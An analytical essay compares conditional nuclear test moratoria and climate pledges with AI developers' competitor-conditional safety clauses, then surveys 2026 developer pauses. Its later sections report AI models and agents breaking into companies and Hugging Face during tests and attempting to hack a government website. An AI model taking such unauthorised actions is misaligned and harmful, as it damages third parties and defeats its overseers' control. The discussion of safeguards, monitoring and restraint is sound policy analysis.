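Eisenhower responded on 7 November with a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He declared that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being" and he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop soon. It did stop, and the three governments kept to the moratorium until September 1961, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. Eisenhower's patience may not have caused this, since the Soviet Union could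 have stopped simply because it had finished its test series. But if he had resumed testing, as his condition allowed, he would have ended the moratorium in its second week.

In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear testing to the end of the year. The Soviet government replied with a pledge not to resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume", as quoted in The Press' *ATOM TESTS* (1959). Only a Western test would release it from this pledge. TIME noted that the United States now had to choose between continuing its suspension and taking the propaganda loss of testing first.

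Eisenhower let the formal American promise not to test expire at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), dated 29 December, he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention in advance. He did not say how much notice it would give. The Soviet Union had by then promised not to test unless the West did.

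### France's tests and the Soviet resumption

France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, while all the existing nuclear powers were observing the moratorium, according to *Britain's Safety Arguments*. By 25 April 1961 it had carried out four tests, according to South African History Online. France's first test met the Soviet condition if the "Western Powers" included France, but no test had met it if the phrase meant only the two Western governments at the talks.

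The Soviet Union did not resume testing at once. On 15 May 1961, its delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to walk out of the talks and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. The Press' *TEST BAN TALKS* (1961) reports that he claimed the United States and Britain encouraged the French tests and benefited from the results. The American and British delegations denied this. Khrushchev later said that the results of any NATO member's tests went into a common "pool".

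This argument was self-serving but not absurd. If allies share results, one ally's test can help them all, and a promise that counts only the other party's own tests would not account for that. The Soviet leadership had seen the same problem on its own side. In a June 1959 letter (Wilson Center, 1959), it warned China that once the powers had signed a ban, a Chinese test would probably give the West grounds to abandon the ban. A clause about "another" AI developer leaves room for a similar dispute if two companies share models or research.

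Charles Stelle, the acting American representative, pointed out in Geneva on 9 September that France had not tested again after the May threat (record reproduced by ICAAD). So when Moscow announced on 30 August that it was resuming tests, France had not done what Tsarapkin warned against, even on the broadest reading of his warning. The Soviet government blamed the policy of the leading NATO powers, the earlier French explosions and West German rearmament. The White House (1961) called the crisis over Germany and Berlin a pretext.

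Khrushchev made the decision in July, before it was announced, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. At a meeting in the Kremlin, only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. American intelligence analysts put the decision in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites, according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). They thought that work on missile defences was probably the most urgent technical reason, and that Western firmness over Berlin was the political reason.

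The analysts added that the United States had seemed unlikely to test soon, so the Soviet Union had to decide whether to proceed "without the benefit of prior US resumption". If they were right, Moscow would have preferred the United States to go first and give it an excuse, and went ahead when that didn't happen. This was a rival's judgement, written within days of the event, though the date fits the account of Sakharov's objection. There was also pressure to test on the American side, where generals and scientists feared that the United States was losing the nuclear lead it had held in October 1958. The historians Burr and Montford (2003) conclude that pressure for testing on both sides ended the moratorium.

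Moscow broadcast its announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, and the first explosion followed within about two days. The US government had already learned of the announcement through intelligence channels, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Two days' warning was of limited use because, by TIME's account, the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test. A government that prepared secretly during a moratorium could therefore gain an advantage over one that did not.

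President John F. Kennedy had every justification for resuming nuclear tests at once, but he waited. According to *Kennedy May Raise Test Issue At U.N* (Papers Past), he did so because he considered the American stockpile "wholly adequate" and expected the West to gain from worldwide anger at Moscow. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, advised him to let neutral countries react for a day or two (*Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, 1961).

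The wait lasted less than a week. On 5 September, after further Soviet tests, Kennedy issued his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961). By the first American test later that month, the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range. Kennedy kept the American tests underground to avoid fallout, while the Soviet Union was testing in the atmosphere. This resembles OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless competitor, except that Kennedy had not promised to maintain the difference, and the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962.

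### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–1987

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they went on testing underground. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's underground tests on 6 August 1985. He said the halt would end on 31 December unless the United States joined it.

The United States did not join. A White House spokesman said the country needed to test because nuclear weapons remained important to deterrence and the Soviet Union had made rapid gains. He also stressed the U.S. demand for on-site measurement of tests, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't."

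Gorbachev renewed the moratorium anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* traces the extensions to August 1986. In January he extended it to 31 March, and in March he promised to continue until the next American explosion. The United States tested on 22 March and 10 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium* reported that the day after the second test, the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment" but did not say when or whether it would test. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev reinstated the halt until 6 August, and on 18 August he extended it to 1 January 1987.

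Gorbachev was partly addressing the American and European public. An American analysis of 20 August 1986, held by the Reagan Library (1986), concluded that his latest extension of the Soviet moratorium was aimed mainly at critics of President Ronald Reagan's refusal to accept a test ban. The House of Representatives had already passed a resolution in favour of a ban. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the moratorium as one of three case studies. It argues that such one-sided steps can be quick and flexible and can restart stalled talks, but usually lack cooperative monitoring.

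Each time Gorbachev renewed the moratorium after American tests, however, he weakened it as a means of getting the American government to stop, because Washington had less reason to believe that further tests would end Soviet restraint. By December 1986, the United States had carried out 24 tests during the moratorium, four of them unannounced, according to a Soviet count in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Diplomats said that the Soviet military, which believed it was falling behind, was pressing Gorbachev to resume testing.

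On 8 December 1986, a group of senior officials proposed announcing that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Their draft resolution (Wilson Center, 1986) also set out a propaganda campaign and a one-week deadline for the defence ministry and a state commission to submit plans for Soviet tests in 1987. The government made the announcement ten days later.

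The wording was still conditional, but the condition did little to restrain either side. The United States had made clear that it would go on testing, and Soviet officials were already planning their own tests. The condition let Moscow wait for Washington to test first and take the blame. The United States tested in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

### An American ban that another country's test can lift

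The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. That August, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell had proposed restrictions on testing in an amendment that the Federation of American Scientists quotes in part. Congress enacted the restrictions on 2 October, according to the legislative history on Justia. The law bans underground American tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban is lifted.

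Congress made this trigger very easy to meet. A test of any size by any foreign state is enough, whether or not that state is a serious rival. Nobody has to confirm the facts "rigorously", as OpenAI must, or show that the test has put the United States at a disadvantage. A foreign test only lifts Congress's prohibition and does not require the government to resume testing.

In July 1993, President Bill Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing, which had begun in October 1992, as long as no other country tested. After China tested in October 1993, Clinton ordered preparations for American tests, but the United States did not carry any out.

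It did not respond to France's tests with its own either. In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced eight tests, to begin that September. He stopped after six, having faced far more protest than his advisers had expected. Analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military benefit.

India met the condition in the American law in May 1998, when it broke its own 24-year moratorium. Pakistan followed with six tests on 28 and 30 May. Clinton imposed sanctions on India two days after its first test that month and invoked similar ones against Pakistan on 30 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). The sanctions penalized the countries that had tested, which an American test would not have done.

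The clause was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026, in the section *Testing of nuclear weapons*. By its plain wording, though, the ban was lifted in May 1998. Since then, the policy of successive presidents has kept the United States from testing.

### Why governments held back

| Promise | Condition that would end it | What other states did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 1958 | Soviet tests | The Soviet Union tested before and after the talks opened | Kept the suspension |
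| Soviet Union, August 1959 | Tests by the "Western Powers" | France tested from February 1960; the United States and Britain did not | Resumed only in September 1961 |
| Soviet Union, March 1986 | The next American test | The United States tested on 10 April | Declared itself free, then renewed the moratorium |
| Soviet Union, December 1986 | The first American test of 1987 | The United States tested in February | Resumed the same month |
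| United States, July 1993 | A test by any other country | China tested in October | Prepared to test, but did not |
| United States, law covering the period after September 1996 | A test by any foreign state | India and Pakistan tested in 1998 | Imposed sanctions; did not test |

The fourth case is the only one in which a government promptly resumed testing, as its condition allowed, after a rival's test. A government can decide that its moratorium is still worthwhile even after another country meets the condition for ending it.

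Eisenhower still had a treaty to gain, since he had offered the suspension to help the negotiations and they had barely begun when the Soviet Union tested. A state that resumed testing also risked blame, even if it had a good excuse. In July 1961, India wrote that any state that resumed would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences. American analysts expected that explanations would do little to reduce popular criticism of a US resumption, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

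The United States, the leading nuclear power, also has relatively little to learn from another explosion. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and now relies on computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Experts told Losey (2025) that if it resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. Even after China tested in 1993 and India in 1998, the United States would still have lost more from a general return to testing than it would have gained from its own tests.

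OpenAI has the same choice as these governments, since its clause allows it to adjust its safeguards but does not require it to. Like them, it would risk giving others an excuse to follow if it lowered its safeguards. But it has more to gain from doing so, because a developer that drops an expensive filter can save money or win customers at once. Few people would protest against weaker monitoring of an internal model as they did against fallout. The governments' patience is therefore good evidence that a developer can choose not to use such a clause when its conditions are met, but only weak evidence about how likely that is.

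### Testing "on an equal basis"

No treaty in force requires nuclear-armed countries to stop all tests. The United Nations adopted a comprehensive test ban in September 1996, but 44 named countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the Russian authorities blame the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect. Even so, countries have conducted fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

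In October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not say which tests he meant. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* notes that President Vladimir Putin had announced a test of a nuclear-powered underwater drone the day before. That test involved no nuclear explosion, so the United States could have matched it without one.

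In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, clarified that "equal basis" meant responding to a standard that China or Russia had already set, and ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those it accused the two countries of conducting secretly. Both countries deny the accusations.

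Yeaw's main example was an event near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. He said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that China had probably muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. He put its force at ten tonnes of TNT, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino” dacă SUA vor relua testele*. The organisation that monitors the test ban found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but said it can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, 50 times the alleged size. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and saw no unusual activity at the site in satellite images.

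The United States could therefore claim that its rivals had met the condition without being able to prove it to others, and China could not easily disprove the claim. Russia has warned of a "domino effect" if the United States tests. At the end of August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning against a resumption of testing, and neither Washington nor Moscow had carried out its threat to test.

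A large explosion is much harder to dispute, because other countries can detect it from outside. In 1961, the United States announced the approximate location and size of the first new Soviet test, and that it took place in the atmosphere, before Moscow admitted to it. Scientists from both sides had concluded in 1958 that supervising a ban was technically possible. The long arguments in Geneva were largely about small underground tests, after the West discovered that a country could hide them from seismographs in caves. The United States first wanted 20 inspections a year, then 17, then 12, while the Soviet Union thought three were enough.

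The main difference between nuclear tests and AI safeguards is that instruments in another country can't record a developer's failure to protect its model weights or monitor its internal systems. A competitor judging those safeguards is more like the analysts who disagree about Lop Nur than the Americans who detected the Soviet test in 1961, but it lacks even the seismic record those analysts have.

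## Climate pledges that depended on other countries

Governments that tied their climate targets to other countries' efforts had trouble settling whether those countries had done enough, even though countries publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI developer knows far less about its competitors' safeguards than a government knows about its neighbours' emissions.

Several governments split their targets for 2020 in two. They promised one cut whatever anyone else did, and a larger one only if other countries also acted. Australia's Climate Change Authority, a public body that advised the government on targets, listed these four examples in its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014):

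| Party | Base year | Unconditional cut by 2020 | Conditional cut by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1990 | 20% | 30% |
| Norway | 1990 | 30% | 40% |
| New Zealand | 1990 | 5% | 10–20% |
| Australia | 2000 | 5% | Up to 15%, or 25% |

### The European Union's two targets

In the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007), from a summit in March that year, EU leaders made "a firm independent commitment" to cut emissions by at least 20 per cent. They also endorsed a 30 per cent cut as the EU's contribution to a global agreement, on two conditions. Other developed countries had to commit to "comparable emission reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to contribute adequately, according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

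The EU meant its lower, unilateral target to set an example and its higher target of 30 per cent to help it bargain. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, called 30 per cent a benchmark for a worldwide agreement and said the unilateral commitment would help convince the United States and others, according to Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*.

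In December 2008, EU leaders tied the offer to an "ambitious and comprehensive global agreement" at the Copenhagen climate summit a year later. The summit produced no such agreement. Countries responsible for about 80 per cent of emissions made pledges, but in its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), the European Commission judged these too weak to keep warming below 2°C. It concluded that the conditions for moving to 30 per cent were "clearly not met".

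The Commission could reach this conclusion without deciding what "comparable" meant. There was no comprehensive agreement, so the condition failed no matter how good any single country's pledge was.

Most of the Commission's paper is about cost, which the conditions did not mention. In 2008, the Commission had expected the 20 per cent target to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. Emissions then fell in the recession, to about 14 per cent below their 1990 level in 2009, and the estimate dropped to €48 billion. Moving to 30 per cent would cost another €33 billion, for a total of €81 billion. This was only €11 billion more than the 2008 estimate for the lower target, although companies now had less money to invest.

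The Commission also examined carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries with weaker climate policies, raising global emissions. It found that this risk was limited. If other countries did no more than their lowest pledges, moving to 30 per cent would reduce output in most energy-intensive industries by about another 1 per cent, as long as those industries kept their special protection, such as free emission allowances.

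From the start, the EU was to judge for itself whether the conditions had been met. In March 2010, its leaders repeated that the EU would "take a decision" on its conditional offer, according to Hedegaard's *Statement of Connie Hedegaard, European Commissioner for Climate Action, on Council Conclusions* (2010). The Commission wrote that this political decision had to take account of the international context and the economic consequences at home. In its October conclusions, the Council of the European Union (2010) resolved to keep examining the options and to return to them by the following spring. The EU never adopted the 30 per cent target for 2020.

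### What "comparable" could mean

EU leaders did not define "comparable" in 2007. They came closest when they said that developed countries should together cut their emissions by about 30 per cent from 1990 levels, but they did not say how much each country should cut.

Governments also measured their cuts from different years. The United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent from its 2005 level. If a country's emissions had grown by 20 per cent between 1990 and 2005, a 17 per cent cut from the 2005 level would only return them to roughly their 1990 level (1.20 × 0.83 ≈ 1.00). That country could present its offer as nearly equal to Europe's 20 per cent, and a European negotiator measuring from 1990 could reply that it was no cut at all.

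An adequate contribution from a developing country was even harder to define. China pledged to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels. If its economy tripled, its emissions would still grow by 65 per cent even with a 45 per cent reduction (3 × 0.55 = 1.65). But the Climate Change Authority estimated that the pledge would keep China's emissions in 2020 about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tonnes below what they would otherwise have been.

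The EU's own higher target, a 30 per cent cut, raised a similar question. The European Commission estimated that emissions inside the EU would fall by only 25 per cent. Unused allowances from earlier years and credits for reductions in other countries would make up the difference. A government that didn't count such credits could have argued that the EU was not really offering 30 per cent.

### Australia's published conditions

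Australia's conditions were more specific. It promised to cut emissions by 5 per cent unconditionally. It would raise the cut to 15 per cent under a global agreement in which major developing economies substantially restrained their emissions and advanced economies made commitments comparable to Australia's. It would raise the cut to 25 per cent if the world reached a deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide or lower.

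In February 2014, the Climate Change Authority found that other countries had met the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent but not those for 25 per cent. It could not say whether they had met the conditions for 15 per cent, because some elements were in place and others were marginal. Outsiders can challenge this graded answer on more points than the Commission's finding of "clearly not met".

The Authority recommended a cut of at least 15 per cent. In his *Statement*, its chair, Bernie Fraser (2014), called this a significant tightening of the existing commitment. The Authority looked beyond the government's conditions because it also had to consider how Australia's efforts compared with those of other key countries. It thought a 15 per cent cut, plus credit carried over from an earlier period, would be broadly comparable with what countries such as the United States were doing.

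Despite this advice, the government kept the target at 5 per cent. Prime Minister Tony Abbott had already introduced a bill to abolish the Authority, according to AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014). He had also promised to repeal the country's carbon tax and pay businesses to pollute less instead. The published conditions made it easier to show that Australia was doing less than it had offered, but they gave nobody the power to make it do more. The government could also argue that it had never said what it would do if global action exceeded the conditions for 5 per cent but did not clearly meet those for 15.

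Conditions can also narrow the debate. The Shaping Tomorrow's World post *Australian Climate Change Authority (CCA): Draft report released on targets* criticized the Authority's earlier draft for staying within the government's range, although the Authority's mandate set no such limit. The debate then became about whether other countries had done enough to satisfy Australia, when their targets were already nowhere near what was required.

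If several governments set such conditions, they can all be left waiting for one another. The Authority warned that other countries could use weak action by Australia as a reason to delay their own. A government that keeps to its lower target while it waits also gives the others reason to say their conditions have not been met.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, and many pledges again have an unconditional and a conditional part. The UN Environment Programme, which adds up the pledges every year, describes the conditional ones as "requiring external support" (UNEP (2025)), which is a different kind of condition from the EU's. Indonesia had already set such a condition in its pledge for 2020, when it planned to keep emissions 26 per cent below the level it otherwise expected, and up to 41 per cent below with international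 support.

Some countries pledge larger emissions cuts on the condition that others help pay for them. Such a country can tell whether the money has arrived, and any donor that wants the larger cut can help fund it. A country that instead makes its pledge depend on others cutting their own emissions has to decide how much is enough. A pledge can contain both conditions, so UNEP's total for conditional pledges does not show how much more governments would do if their rivals did more.

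UNEP's latest report, from October 2026, projects that global emissions would fall from 2025 levels by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035 if countries fully carried out their current pledges, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the lower ends of these ranges cover only the unconditional pledges and the upper ends add the conditional ones, the conditional pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by a further 2.3 billion tonnes or so, which is 4 per cent of the 58.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025.

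Most of the shortfall would remain even if countries carried out their conditional pledges in full. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, reports that emissions in 2035 would then be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C and 16 billion tonnes above the path that UNEP now considers the closest possible to the 1.5°C goal.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP also removed the United States' pledge from its totals because the country had withdrawn from the agreement. The withdrawal does not release any other country from the unconditional part of its pledge, but a government whose whole pledge depended on American effort could have dropped it.

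In the 2025 report, unconditional pledges alone would leave emissions in 2030 12 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C path and 20 billion too high for the 1.5°C path. The conditional pledges would reduce each gap by only about 2 billion tonnes, according to Mail & Guardian. UNEP estimated that warming would reach up to 2.5°C with the unconditional pledges and up to 2.3°C with both. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from countries pledging too little, even when their conditional pledges are counted.

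### "I will if you will"

Shortly before the Paris summit, the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a different kind of conditional promise in the *Nature* article "Price carbon — I will if you will". They wanted countries to negotiate one common commitment instead of each choosing its own. Every country would promise to charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions if the others did too.

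An invented example shows why this could help. Ten countries can each spend up to 10 units on cutting emissions, and every unit spent produces 2 units of benefit, shared equally among the ten. A country that spends 1 unit alone gets back only 0.2, so it has no selfish reason to spend anything. Suppose instead that each country makes an offer and all of them must spend the lowest amount offered. If the lowest offer rises by 1 unit, every country spends 1 more and gets back 2. No country can gain by offering less than 10, and a high offer is safe because no country has to spend more than the lowest offer.

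A common carbon price also avoids much of the argument about whether countries' pledges are comparable, because it needs no base year and no forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been. AI safety measures have no common unit of this kind.

The example assumes that all countries benefit equally, but a poor country or an oil exporter might prefer a very low price, and its low offer would then keep the price down for everyone. MacKay and his colleagues proposed payments from rich countries to poor ones to partly address this. The example also ignores that a government could charge the agreed price and quietly offset it by subsidising fuel or cutting other energy taxes. Even if every country charged the full price, nobody could be sure how far emissions would fall.

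Another objection is that a country can refuse to join. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2015 that an agreement without penalties for outsiders would achieve little, and proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from everyone else. The European Commission had considered a related measure in 2010, which would have made importers buy emission allowances for certain goods. It expected that it would be hard to verify the emissions of individual factories abroad and to comply with world trade rules. Foreign producers might also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the dirtier ones at home.

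### Conditions that raise a commitment and conditions that lower it

The EU's condition could only raise its commitment, while OpenAI's relaxation clause is meant to lower one. This difference need not change the result if everyone agrees on the facts. The EU could have promised a 30 per cent cut and reserved the right to go down to 20 per cent if other countries did not make comparable cuts. Its commitment would still have been 30 per cent if they did and 20 per cent if they didn't.

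The two versions differ when other countries' efforts are in doubt. The EU's actual wording kept the target at 20 per cent in that case. The reversed wording would have required the EU to show that the others had fallen short before it could lower its target from 30 per cent. OpenAI's clause resembles the reversed wording, and Anthropic's matching commitment resembles the actual one.

If the EU misjudged the other countries' pledges, it would miss a chance to cut emissions further, but it would still have to cut them by 20 per cent. OpenAI, however, could end up with less protection than it had promised if it misjudges a competitor.

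The EU's promise still meant something after Copenhagen because it included a fixed, unconditional number, whereas OpenAI's minimum depends on the careless competitor's safeguards. A company could copy the climate pledges by naming safeguards it would never drop, such as a certain standard of security for model weights, and making only the rest conditional. Google DeepMind's 2025 statement that its adoption of safety protocols "may depend on" the rest of the field included no such unconditional commitment.

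The value of an unconditional commitment depends on how much it requires. The recession made the EU's unconditional 20 per cent target much easier to reach, and the EU did not tighten it in response. Anthropic intends to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but those plans could similarly come to require less if technical progress made them easy or if the company revised the goals behind them.

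The word "comparable" appears in both the EU's offer and OpenAI's clause, and in both cases the party that decides whether others have met that standard saves money by finding that they haven't. That finding spared the EU an estimated €33 billion in costs in 2020. A developer that found the same of a competitor could save on monitoring or release a model sooner. Australia's arrangement suggests a partial remedy, which is to have an outside body apply published conditions and report which ones competitors have met. The developer could still ignore the report, as Abbott's government did, but the public would know that it had.

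## How developers acted in 2025 and 2026

No outside body reports on whether competitors have met the conditions in AI developers' frameworks, so evidence that a developer has used a competitor-conditional clause comes mainly from what developers publish. Australia's emissions targets also had conditions, and the Climate Change Authority reported on whether those had been met.

### Signs that a developer has used a clause

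It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used its relaxation clause, but the company's statements in 2026 suggest that it hasn't. In September, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November, OpenAI complained that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards, which is hard to reconcile with having "rigorously" confirmed that one of them fell short.

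OpenAI could have tried to argue that its competitors were careless. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from that summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that its systems had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a misconfigured security test. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

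These incidents alone would not have triggered the clause. OpenAI would also have had to show that the models were at its High or Critical level and that their safeguards as a whole were not comparable to its own. It was also in a poor position to accuse anyone, since its own model had broken into Hugging Face. Still, a company that wanted an excuse to invoke the clause could have started with these incidents, but OpenAI announced stricter monitoring instead.

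If OpenAI had acknowledged no adjustment in its system cards and safety posts since April 2025, that would be good evidence that it had never formally lowered its requirements. It would be much weaker evidence that competitors had never influenced its safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce what it concludes about competitors in routine reviews. It also wouldn't show whether OpenAI thought the trigger had been met. A company can conclude that a competitor is careless and keep its own safeguards anyway, just as the United States did not test after China's nuclear test in 1993.

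According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic may have analysed marginal risk without basing any decision on it.

Anthropic's August report rated none of its four threat models above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic did not need to point to its competitors, since it considered its absolute risk low. However, the ratings cover only Anthropic's own models, while its marginal-risk procedure depends on the risk from the whole industry. Anthropic's February report included a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier and a determination of whether they justified the risks. This determination is not evidence that Anthropic used the marginal-risk procedure, because its policy requires such a determination in every report.

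Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The lapse did not involve a clause about competitors, and none of the conditions on such a clause would have prevented it.

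### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed or paused work several times in the second half of 2026. In August it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Brockman said that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved engineers to securing its systems (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

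In a broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

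No competitor-conditional clause required any of this, since OpenAI's clause can only permit weaker safeguards. Other parts of the company's framework may have required some of it. The framework already called for stronger protection at the Critical level, which OpenAI suspected Astra had reached, so the company was partly keeping an existing commitment when it delayed that model.

Anthropic kept training models while OpenAI held back. In July it completed an internal model that outside researchers call Model 2. It completed Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic wrote in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, so OpenAI did not face it as a commercial rival. But Anthropic could still use its unreleased models for research, and its staff reported that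 doing so made them much more productive. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally.

OpenAI had not abandoned the frontier either, since by November it had an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. In October, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI models, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Altman's description of the proposal doesn't mean he supported it, but a company that took it seriously would have a strong reason not to fall behind.

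### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company was using the time to move technical staff to this work and build computing systems that would better protect model weights. The Straits Times reported that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

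Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said some advanced models had not met the standards the company considered necessary for more capable systems. Anthropic separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Amodei called the effects "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

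The pause in releases probably cost Anthropic less than it would have a month earlier, because the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It had also raised $81 billion by going public on 19 November, before it announced the delay. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of that announcement, although other news could have moved them.

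Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Researchers will have that time to examine the model. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how often it finishes a model. If it finished one every six weeks, roughly the rate from July to October, a 14-day wait would leave four weeks in which each model could help develop the next. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be finished before the wait ended, so no model could help develop its immediate successor.

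### Responses to incidents and precautions without one

Amodei said the training delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern that one had occurred. Most of the other restraint in 2026 was a response to such an incident or concern.

| Restraint | Date and length | Stated reason | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed the release of Astra | August 2026 | It could not rule out critical cyber capabilities | Findings about the model |
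| OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects | During a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident | To secure its systems | An incident |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026 | Safety and security work | Probably incidents |
| OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Findings about the model |
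| Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026 | Some models had not met its standards | Findings about the models |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment | Precaution |
| Anthropic introduced a wait before new models help build later ones | Announced 30 November 2026, 14 days per model | Time to examine each model first | Precaution |

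The September pause is the hardest to classify. OpenAI gave safety and security work as the reason, but problems with its agents were continuing at the time. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of agents it had attributed to OpenAI in a similar period, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI.

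A company that pauses after an incident may be protecting itself from lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing failure, which it would have reason to do whatever its competitors did. A precaution taken without an incident is better evidence that a developer will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. Anthropic was still under some outside pressure when it delayed, because its models had hacked three organisations in tests and its chief executive had spent the autumn telling other developers to slow down.

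### An offer that OpenAI matched

Anthropic and OpenAI also responded to each other's safety measures by strengthening their own, the opposite of what a relaxation clause allows. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without asking competitors to do the same first. The other two steps in his plan needed other parties to act: governments and industry would govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China.

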